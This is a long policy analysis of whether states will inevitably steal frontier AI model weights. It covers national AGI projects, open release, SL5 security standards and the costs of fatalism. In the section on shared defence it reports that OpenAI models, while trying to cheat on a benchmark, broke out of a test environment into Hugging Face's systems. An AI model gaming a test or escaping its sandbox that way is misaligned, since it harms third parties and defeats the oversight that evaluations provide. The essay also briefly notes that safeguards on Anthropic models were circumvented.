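Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, within a few years, and he expected stealing it to become every intelligence service's top priority. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China would probably steal it even if companies did everything they could on their own, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

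Unlike a company, a government can vet staff intensively, threaten to imprison people who leak secrets, and draw on what the NSA knows about how states attack. Aschenbrenner also argued that competition stops companies from protecting themselves properly. A developer that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose business to one that doesn't, but the country is better off with that slowdown than with full speed and everything stolen.

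In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could succeed. The Harris brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer.

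In an earlier investigation, company insiders said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If they are right, the theft these strategies assume is already happening. But the insiders are anonymous and no government has confirmed what they said, so their claim is better treated as a lead than as an established fact.

### Four degrees of government involvement

The government could do much less than run a Manhattan Project. The table lists four options, from the least government control to the most.

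| Option | What the government does | Main protection it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with security | Shares classified warnings, helps vet staff, tests defences | Knowledge of how states attack; counter-intelligence | Developers can refuse measures that slow them down |
| Mandatory standards | Sets minimum security and checks it | Every domestic competitor bears the same cost | A developer can pass an audit and still have a spy on its staff |
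| Government facilities | Houses the most sensitive weights at guarded sites | Guards, isolated networks, checked hardware | A thief can copy the weights before they arrive |
| Single national project | Directs frontier development | All of the above, with no domestic race | Concentrates power and puts everything in one place |

In his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith favoured combining government help with serious standards for developers. He wanted agencies to share classified intelligence with developers, coordinate the response to break-ins and support investigations. An agency spying on the attackers may be able to warn a company about an intrusion the company would otherwise miss. The FBI can also investigate a suspected spy, whereas an employer can do little more than dismiss one.

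Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued for mandatory rules that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of the riskiest models would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearances, and those models would count as state secrets. Arnold thought this might make a full Manhattan-style project unnecessary.

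For the third option, IFP wants the defence and intelligence agencies to work with the government's AI testing centre to build a prototype data centre at SL4 or SL5. Developers could move highly sensitive weights there if necessary. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. That is cheap by the industry's standards, but the pilot would only run finished models, so it would not protect weights during training.

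A guarded site would probably resemble the sealed facilities where American officials handle classified material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes thick walls that block eavesdropping, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and a ban on phones. An AI project would also have to check its hardware for tampering.

Checking hardware is difficult. Harris and Harris give the example of a small chip that monitors a server, even when the server is off, and has privileged access to the rest of the machine. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's supply of these chips, which makes it an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. They suggest that the government could pay for a trusted alternative. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing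 the parts, which would take years.

Even their version of a national project would leave much of the work to companies. The Department of Energy would probably oversee it, but most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research day to day. Private investors would keep funding more capable models for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight.

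The project would also need new data centres far from cities. Several teams were studying whether existing data centres could be made secure enough, and had tentatively concluded that they could not. Harris and Harris wanted to combine these defences with operations against foreign spies and rival AI projects. Those operations could provoke the kind of retaliation that MAIM relies on to deter states from racing.

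### Whether governments keep secrets any better

Government programmes have been breached before. Soviet spies infiltrated the original Manhattan Project, and the NSA lost EternalBlue. Two of the main protections that a national project would add are security clearances and isolated networks. Aschenbrenner's own list of past attacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an atomic weapons programme that was cut off from outside networks.

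After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many of the agency's secrets in 2013, the NSA began to require two people to approve sensitive actions and to monitor its staff for unusual behaviour. Defenders of government control can cite these reforms as evidence that agencies learn from their failures. But the Shadow Brokers started publishing the NSA's hacking tools in 2016, so the reforms either came too late to protect those tools or were not enough.

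A government project is worthwhile if it is much harder to steal from than a company, even if its security is imperfect. Spying on the Manhattan Project sped up the Soviet bomb program by only a year or two, though stolen weights would be useful much sooner than stolen bomb designs.

### Vetting and foreign-born researchers

A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were foreign-born and that many were Chinese nationals. By one measure AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. Strict vetting could therefore exclude many of the people an American project would most want to hire.

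The concern is mostly about coercion. According to Harris and Harris, the Chinese government pressures researchers abroad, including some American citizens, by threatening their relatives in China. A project that excluded everyone with family there would turn away many people who had done nothing wrong. Some might go to work for Chinese companies instead.

Even researchers who could pass a background check might not want to join a government project. A standard government check can take months or years. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather work at a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris are more optimistic because they think many frontier researchers consider their work a calling and would put up with a lot to stay involved. They also suggest expanding a programme that lets US national laboratories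 hire foreigners with limited access to secrets.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study on protecting weights, says the strictest rules have to apply only to small groups, since most of a developer's staff don't need to read the full weights. That is a good answer for weights. A company with 2,000 researchers might have to put only 50 of them through the most intensive checks.

The argument is less convincing for algorithmic insights, because researchers need to understand a method to improve it. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at each developer need the key details of any one breakthrough. But Harris and Harris's interviewees believed that a ten-minute conversation between experts could convey an idea that made training ten times more efficient. Keeping such ideas secret would require separating researchers who now learn from one another.

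### One target or several

Merging the frontier developers would give a thief fewer places to attack, but a much more valuable target. According to RAND, even the strongest states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, which helps in comparing these two effects. In the invented example below, each operation succeeds or fails independently, and a single success is enough to steal a frontier model.

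| Arrangement | Operations | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies, ordinary security | 4 | 50% | 94% |
| Several companies, government-backed security | 4 | 20% | 59% |
| Single project, same security | 4 | 20% | 59% |
| Single project, better security because it has fewer sites and staff | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| The same project, after the thief doubles its effort | 8 | 10% | 57% |

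Most of the improvement comes from better security, which the government could provide to several companies without merging them. Merging helps if it makes each attack harder, but that gain can disappear if the merged project attracts more attacks because it has more to steal. The example also leaves out the risk that one theft from a merged project could expose the best ideas of every American developer.

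A single project would also be easier to sabotage. Special forces veterans described to Harris and Harris an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. That attack has a cheap fix, but other attacks would still be possible. If the project lost its only secure site, it would have to stop work or move its models somewhere less secure, where they would be easier to steal. Spreading the work among several sites would expose the links between them. The project could not be hidden either, because everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its electricity use would give it away.

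In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson at Forethought, a research organisation, compared having one Western AGI project with having several. They tentatively opposed a single project. They thought its effect on security was unclear, and they worried mainly that it would concentrate power.

### Who would control the project

Harris and Harris also worry about concentrated power, even though they want the government much more involved. If a national project succeeded, a few people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A political appointee with a four-year job could end up with more power than any leader in history. Strict secrecy would make this worse because fewer people would know enough about the project to object.

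The proposal would put checks in place before the project needs them. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers' accounts. Researchers who reported problems would have legal protection. The project would also need a way to halt development if it found a serious breach.

Harris and Harris point out that a private company with superintelligence would have the same problem, and that a Chinese government project would have no democratic oversight at all. Both points are fair, but they don't show that a single project is the best alternative. Several private developers could follow strict government security rules and still compete, and none would control all of the country's AI capability.

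### A project needs theft to be preventable

If a state will steal the weights no matter who guards them, a national project won't prevent the theft. Suppose that private developers face a 70% chance of theft, and that a theft would cause harm *H*. A project that cut the chance to 10% would reduce the expected harm by 60% of *H*. A project that cut it only to 60% would reduce the expected harm by 10% of *H*, while still bringing the full expense and concentration of power.

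People who want a national project because of theft have to believe that someone can prevent it. Aschenbrenner accepts this and rejects fatalism. In 2024 he thought China was probably not yet trying its hardest to steal AGI, so American security only had to improve faster than Chinese espionage. But launching a national project would show China exactly how valuable the American government considered the target.

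Harris and Harris concede that perfect security is impossible. They hope at least to force attackers to reveal themselves, so that the United States can threaten retaliation. This approach may work better against sabotage than against theft, which the victim may never notice.

Timing is also a problem. Harris and Harris warned in April 2025 that a secure data centre might be useful only if construction began within months. A government that waits until models are obviously dangerous may have to either train them with inadequate security or hold back until the new site is ready. In the meantime, it would need some of the restraint that private developers find so hard.

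### What the United States had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States had not launched a national project or passed a federal law requiring frontier developers to protect their weights. It had taken several smaller steps, most of them aimed at other problems.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The controls cover risks such as a model hacking other systems, but Mascellino mentions no commitment to stop spies from copying the weights.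 The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

An executive order in June had set up another voluntary arrangement, under which developers work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), the government had not published the resulting framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it included any measures for guarding weights.

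Also in June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Such controls can stop a company from sending a model abroad, but they are less likely to stop a foreign spy from stealing one, because the theft is already illegal.

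Illinois has gone further than the federal government. From 1 January 2027, a state law will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of their weights, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. This is the kind of mandatory standard Arnold wanted, although a state government cannot offer developers the NSA's help in meeting it.

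| Step | Binding? | What it does about weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Unclear, because the framework is unpublished |
| Export licences for Anthropic's models | Yes | Restricts legal transfers, not espionage |
| Illinois law | Yes, from January 2027 | Requires safeguards against theft |
| September accord | No | No reported commitment |

Some AI work is moving into guarded buildings, but mainly for the government's own use. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run AI for intelligence and defence agencies in data centres approved for classified work. Those data centres could protect the copies of models the agencies use, but not copies of the same models on a developer's ordinary servers.

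Pressure for stronger federal action continued through the autumn. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the developers' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision.

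In August, IFP proposed a secure data centre that would deal with weight theft more directly than any of the federal steps. Even if the government began building it now, developers would have to guard their next models themselves until it was ready.

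## Relying on speed or open release instead of secrecy

Some people accept that spies will get American models and still want American companies to develop AI quickly. Some of them expect a fast developer to stay ahead of anyone who steals from it. Others would publish the weights, because they think rival states will have them anyway.

### A stolen model is a snapshot

A thief who copies a model gets it as it was on that day. The developer keeps improving its own copy, and if it does so fast enough, the stolen one soon falls behind.

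Suppose a developer finishes a better model every six months, and a rival state's own models are a year, or two models, behind. The state copies model A two months after the developer finishes it, then needs another two months to run it at a large scale.

| Month | What happens | Developer's lead over the state |
|---|---|---|
| January | Developer finishes model A | Two models |
| March | State copies A | Two models |
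| May | State has A in wide use | None |
| July | Developer finishes model B | One model |
| Next January | Developer finishes model C; the state's own models catch up with A | Two models |

The theft wipes out the lead for two months and halves it for another six. After that, the state is where it would have been without the theft, unless it has used A to speed up its own research.

The argument is most convincing for commercial competition. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model. The developer could release its best model and undercut the thief, because it has more chips and runs them more cheaply. An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, similarly argued that Chinese use of Llama 1, a Meta model from early 2023, was no threat, partly because a model that old is "ancient by AI standards".

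Even a short lead may be worth having. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months, but staying two months ahead is still "incredibly valuable". He opposes policies that would delay American releases by even a month.

### When the thief keeps up

The timeline depends heavily on how soon the next model arrives. If B takes 18 months instead of six, the two sides are level for 14 months, during which the state's own researchers may overtake the developer.

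The timeline also assumes a single theft. If a spy stays inside and also copies B and C, and the state can again use each model four months after its completion, the state has the latest model for two months out of every six and is never more than one model behind.

A thief who also takes the developer's methods can do more than one who takes only the weights. According to Banerjee, weights show how a model is laid out but little else about the research behind it, so someone who has only the current model's weights can't easily build its successor. But Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of all the research and code at American AI companies. If he was right, China would have had the methods for building the next model as well as a copy of the last one.

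Methods also spread without spies. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct other companies' work from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A developer that produces a new model every six months would only just stay ahead of imitators working at that speed.

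Speed is therefore a poor reason to neglect security. Suppose tighter security slowed the developer by 10%, so that model B arrived about 20 days late. If the same measures delayed the theft of A from March to July, the state wouldn't have A in wide use until September. By then the developer would have B, so the two sides would never be level.

### When the next model is much more dangerous

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted a government project to prevent theft, conceded in *Situational Awareness* that it hardly mattered if someone stole GPT-4. He worried about the theft of AGI because he expected much more powerful AI to decide military competition. A developer can lose several ordinary models without much harm and still be badly hurt by losing one that changes what its owner can do.

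AI that improves itself is the clearest example. Zuckerberg writes that such a system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so overpower everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. If a state with a tenth of the developer's computing power stole the model and made this improvement, it would have ten times the effective computing power of a developer that had not. The developer would probably improve the model first if it tried, because it would have more chips, but it might have stopped to check that the model was safe.

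A lead also does little to prevent misuse. If A can help someone make a pathogen, the state can use it for that from May onwards, no matter how good B is.

### The Cold War case for speed and openness

American scientists had a similar argument about military research. In 1970 a Pentagon task force reviewed how well secrecy was working. Its chairman was Frederick Seitz, one of the physicists who in 1946 had predicted an early Soviet bomb, and its members included Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

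A Defense Science Board task force (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stayed secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year of secrecy for vital information. It warned that any lead gained this way would be temporary "unless each advance is followed by another". It also thought secrecy slowed Americans down. In 1946, the government had released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, and the American lead in both fields then grew greatly. The task force thought the government could reduce the amount of technical information it classified by as much as 90%.

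Teller wanted to go further, telling a Harvard audience in 1963 that the United States should "unilaterally abandon secrecy" about technical data because the Russians probably knew it already, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S.* In 1982, in Reason's *The Secrecy Charade*, he proposed declassifying almost everything after a year. He accepted that the Soviet Union was stealing American technology, and thought the best answer was to use openness to help develop it so quickly that the Soviets would struggle to keep up.

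Neither Teller nor the task force would have published everything. The task force thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but judged the idea impractical. It wanted to protect detailed drawings, manufacturing techniques, and serious weapon weaknesses that nobody had yet fixed. Teller acknowledged that although a secret someone can explain in a few sentences won't last, companies have kept complicated know-how secret for long periods.

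Weights are more like the detailed drawings than a scientific idea, since nobody can pass them on in conversation. So this precedent supports publishing AI research more strongly than it supports publishing models.

### Zuckerberg's case for open release

In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg made the best-known argument for publishing models on the grounds that they would be stolen anyway. As TIME reported, he wrote that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies were far from able to stop it from stealing advanced weights. He argued that closed models would therefore be available to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", but not to startups and universities. He concluded that closing models would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

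Andreessen had said much the same that March, in an argument with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who was defending the company's decision to publish less research. Andreessen called the security of American AI companies "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and suggested that China could simply bribe cleaners to plug devices into laptops. He said sarcastically that the obvious conclusion was to nationalise OpenAI. Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that he was mocking the idea that a private company could treat its work like the atomic bomb and keep it secret. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal from OpenAI.

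Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, draws the same conclusion from the number of Chinese nationals at Google and OpenAI. According to their firm's summary of one of his talks, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), keeping secrets "was always a delusion", and trying to mainly kept American innovation from other Americans. The firm invests in startups, many of which would benefit from free models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

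### What Meta and others have done since

Meta became more cautious about open release a year after Zuckerberg's essay. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). He did not suggest that the company's security had improved enough to remove his original reason for openness. Meta was also struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) noted, so commercial reasons may have mattered too.

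In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. According to Reuters, it is smaller than rivals' leading models and can run on a personal computer with one graphics card, though Zuckerberg promised bigger ones soon. Meta's independent directors will now approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model meets them.

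Zuckerberg's 2026 essay relies much less on the argument about espionage. His main argument is now that powerful AI is safest when many people have it and can keep one another in check. He still supports export controls on chips, and he wants companies to give the government partly trained models so that it can strengthen important systems before release. He also accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage" with the most advanced AI. This is hard to reconcile with the view that secrecy achieves nothing, because a head start is only useful if others don't have the model yet.

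Other companies have also defended openness while keeping their best models closed. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that closed models are not inherently safe, partly because they "can be breached". Google and OpenAI signed, although both depend on selling access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

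### One thief is not everyone

If China steals a model's weights, criminal gangs, terrorists and weaker states still don't have them. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 as if China having a model were the same as every adversary having it. A state that steals a frontier model also has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give away the advantage.

China's government supports open models, and Chinese companies publish many of their own. But in a July 2026 speech, President Xi both encouraged open source and called for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. It might not let anyone publish a stolen model that could be used to attack Chinese networks.

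The argument also treats a likely theft as certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival state would do $10 billion of harm with a model and everyone else would do another $5 billion. Publishing the weights would then lead to $15 billion of harm, while the expected harm from keeping them closed is $10 billion multiplied by the chance of theft. Publishing is worthwhile only if its benefits, beyond those of selling access, exceed the difference.

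| Chance of theft if the model stays closed | Expected harm if closed | Harm if published | Benefit needed to justify publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $15 billion | $13 billion |
| 70% | $7 billion | $15 billion | $8 billion |
| Certain | $10 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |

The thief might also fail to keep the model secret, which slightly strengthens the case for publishing. If there were a 30% chance that a stolen copy would reach everyone else, the benefit needed to justify publishing in the middle row would fall from $8 billion to about $7 billion.

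The risk of theft will seldom decide whether to release a model's weights openly, because the harm from people other than the thief having them varies so much between models. That harm may be close to zero for a small model like Muse Glimmer, so Meta can publish the weights without citing the risk of theft. If a model could help an amateur cause a pandemic, the harm might be hundreds of billions of dollars, and even certain theft by China would not justify giving the model to everyone.

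Publishing is also irreversible, so a developer that publishes first can't take the weights back if it later finds that its security would have held. A developer that keeps the model closed can still publish the weights the day after it discovers a theft, if that would help defenders. However, it may never discover the theft, which weakens this reply.

### Wide scrutiny and shared defence

Defenders of open release say it also makes models safer. The July letter compares open weights to open-source software, whose users can all look for flaws and help fix them. Brookings, a Washington research institute, published an argument that open-weight models are not inherently less secure.

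Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that this reasoning suits software but mostly doesn't apply to weights. Programmers can spot a mistake by reading the code, but nobody can do that with a model's weights, and releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace.

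But open weights have been very useful to safety researchers, including those who test safeguards meant to keep working after weights are stolen. This work doesn't necessarily require the newest model to be public. Mowshowitz supports giving selected researchers full access to a closed model's inner workings, although each arrangement creates another chance for the weights to leak. He warns against repeating Meta's experience with Llama 1, which leaked after Meta shared it with researchers through download links.

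The argument for shared defence is stronger, especially if theft has already happened. A hospital facing an attacker with a stolen frontier model would want an equally good model to defend itself. Zuckerberg argues that almost no system would be safe if one person had superhuman hacking ability, but that if everyone had it, they could use it to strengthen every system. He expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same model.

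An incident in July 2026 offers some support for open release. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). According to Zuckerberg, Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch the flaws. Nvidia argued that month that defenders respond more slowly if they can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own computers. It and other American companies also started an alliance to build open tools for defenders.

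Hugging Face managed with models that were already public, though, so the incident doesn't show that developers should publish their most capable ones. Many defenders can use a closed model through the developer's servers, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. Publishing mainly helps those who can't, such as an agency with an isolated network or a company that won't send its data to an outsider. Open-source maintainers are known to have patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so publishing a model that finds flaws would let attackers find the same ones while most were still unpatched.

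Openness is harder to defend in biology. In Anthropic's response to the letter, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, since a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon much faster than anyone could build defences against it. A critic of Zuckerberg's 2024 essay told TIME that defenders have to get lucky every time, because one successful attack is enough.

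Zuckerberg partly answers this in a 2026 essay. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely used them on a large scale, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control dangerous materials more tightly, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if cases of harm began to appear. Tighter control of materials is a good idea whether or not anyone publishes a model. Waiting for cases of harm is much riskier, because the first could be a pandemic, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

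### Publishing after a delay

Teller's one-year limit suggests a compromise in which developers release models a year late. In the earlier timeline, the developer could publish model A the following January, when it has model C and the state's own models have caught up with A. The state would gain almost nothing from the release, whether or not it had stolen A. Startups and universities would still get a good model, and defenders would have had a year to prepare.

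The developer would still need to check what defenders had done during the year. If they had fixed most of the flaws A could find, publishing might be reasonable. If A could help someone make a pathogen and there was still no good defence, the developer should keep A closed for longer, even if a state already had a copy.

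## The reply that theft is preventable and fatalism invites it

Some people reject these strategies' premise that frontier weights will be stolen. They accept that spies will try very hard to steal the weights, but think developers can make theft difficult enough to be unlikely. They also worry that people who call theft inevitable will stop paying for the measures that could prevent it.

### Brundage's case against "security doomers"

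Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made this argument in early 2025 in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He uses "security doomer" half-jokingly for people who think AI developers can't stop the most sophisticated state attackers, and for people who think stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls their view reasonable, since an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Iran guarded its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz very carefully, and the United States and Israel still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an attack that reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

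Brundage answers that developers should concentrate on protecting the weights. They fill a very large file, and almost nobody needs direct access to it, including most researchers at the company that built the model. A developer can therefore restrict what leaves its data centre. Hardware at both ends of each cable would let through only approved kinds of query and response, up to a daily volume, and anything else would trigger a review. Moving the weights would require approval from several people, and nobody could approach the chips unwatched. Well-funded teams would test the defences by continually trying to break in.

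He gives two examples of costly protection that has worked. Nobody has destroyed an American city with a stolen nuclear weapon, though plenty of people would like to. Governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years keeping these weapons safe from thieves but ready to use. The other example is root keys, the secret numbers that underpin the system for proving that websites are genuine. A stolen root key could be worth billions of dollars, yet the organisations that hold these keys routinely keep them safe while people worldwide rely on them to shop and send email.

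Neither example matches weights closely. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft isn't obvious the way a missing warhead is. A root key can stay in a vault most of the time, but a developer has to load its weights onto many chips that run all day. Weights are easier to protect in one respect, because they are far larger than a root key, which is short enough to print on a sheet of paper.

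Costly protection has also failed in the past. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone. The hackers started with some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to get further. Brundage could fairly reply that many contractors needed the F-35's designs to do their work, whereas very few people need a copy of the weights.

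He defines success as making the weights cost much more to steal than to recreate. That target gets harder to reach as models become more expensive to train. The strongest class of attack RAND defines has a budget of up to $1 billion, so if a model costs $5 billion to train, a state could fund five such attacks for the price of training it.

### What Brundage concedes

Brundage doesn't think it is practical for companies to protect most of their algorithmic insights, which are easy to remember and pass on. He would still guard some of them for a while, but he expects the weights to matter more in the end, because an insight is valuable only if someone uses it to make better weights or run them more effectively.

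He also accepts that security is a burden, mainly because it slows people down. Limiting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute. A company could not sustain measures that halved its research speed or annoyed its researchers into leaving for a competitor. Brundage therefore wants the strictest protection for only a few models, and wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing it. He would start with chips that keep weights encrypted outside protected memory, and with free, well-documented software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

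His view of distillation now needs some revision. He thought people sometimes overstated its effect, and that some attackers would still want the weights. NSA, CISA and FBI conclude in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation is the core of those companies' development strategy and significantly shortens their work. A developer that guards its weights perfectly can still lose part of its lead to distillation.

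### A written standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, began in March 2025 and has tried to specify what SL5 would require. Its members include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

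Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They thank the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic for their help, along with Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, but note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a company can't add them at short notice.

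In this design, the developer trains and runs its most dangerous models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out.

The most important measure for preventing theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a speed. At one megabit per second, copying a four-terabyte model takes about a year. A thief who compressed the model to a quarter of its size would still need about three months, or two and a half years if they had to hide the transfer in a tenth of the traffic. The same connection could carry about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for 10,000 copies of the model to each send out two words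 a second.

A limit of 20,000 words a second might be plenty for a company using AI to do its own research, but shared among a billion users of a public chatbot, it comes to fewer than two words per person per day. The task force mainly has in mind a developer that is close to automating AI research, when its best models may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. Until then, a developer that makes its money from customers has to accept much faster connections, which make theft easier.

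### What nobody has built or tested

The draft is specific enough to show how much work remains.

| What SL5 needs | What is missing |
|---|---|
| AI chips that protect weights even if an intruder controls the server | Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks |
| A limit on outgoing data | Nobody has settled how strict it should be |
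| Training in more than one building | It may be impossible if large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives |
| Staff vetting good enough to catch spies | Companies may not manage it without government help |
| Screening of outside data for hidden attacks | No method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker |
| Proof that a site meets the standard | The company certifies itself, which may mean little |

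Chips are a particular problem because new security features take years to design. *AI Security Priorities* drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked the areas most in need of work. They ranked hardware that protects weights in use fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. They ranked detailed rules for testing a developer against top-level attackers second for cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for a company that sells such tests, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

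Commercial tools are also at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the company OPAQUE has published such a standard, but that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

No one has a suitable building either, and a proposal published by IFP puts the cost of full-scale ones at tens of billions of dollars.

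The schedule may be a bigger problem than the engineering. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that the work was about three years late, but was sure that developers could at least make attacks much more expensive. So theft may well be preventable in principle, but the first models for which it really matters could still be stolen.

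### How fatalism fulfils itself

A developer that believes spending can't change the chance of theft will spend very little on preventing it. Theft then becomes more likely, and when it happens, it seems to prove the developer right.

Suppose a developer finishes one important model a year and has a 60% chance of losing it to a state, and each theft would do $5 billion of harm. Security measures costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 40%. In this invented example, the measures would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm a year, but someone could easily mistake them for useless because a 40% chance of theft would remain.

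| Over five years | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft | 99% | 92% |
| Expected number of thefts | 3 | 2 |
| Expected harm | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of the measures | None | $1.5 billion |
| Harm plus cost | $15 billion | $11.5 billion |

The measures prevent one theft in three, which saves $1 billion a year on average, more than three times what they cost. They would be worth their price as long as each theft did more than $1.5 billion of harm. The chance that a state will ever steal a model is almost the same in both columns, so someone who looks only at that chance may wrongly conclude that the money is wasted.

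The measures can be worth adopting even if the developer doubts that they work. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they do nothing, their expected savings are still $500 million a year. Refusing them would make sense only if the developer were more than 70% sure that they were useless.

A fatalist developer also never finds out that it was wrong. If it loses three models in five years, as it expected, it has no way of knowing that it could have protected one of them.

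Chips make this worse because they take a long time to develop. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers have to approach chip makers early in a chip's design, since they can't influence it later. If developers decide in 2026 that nobody will be able to stop a state from stealing weights in 2029, they won't ask for the chips that might have stopped it, and their prediction will come true.

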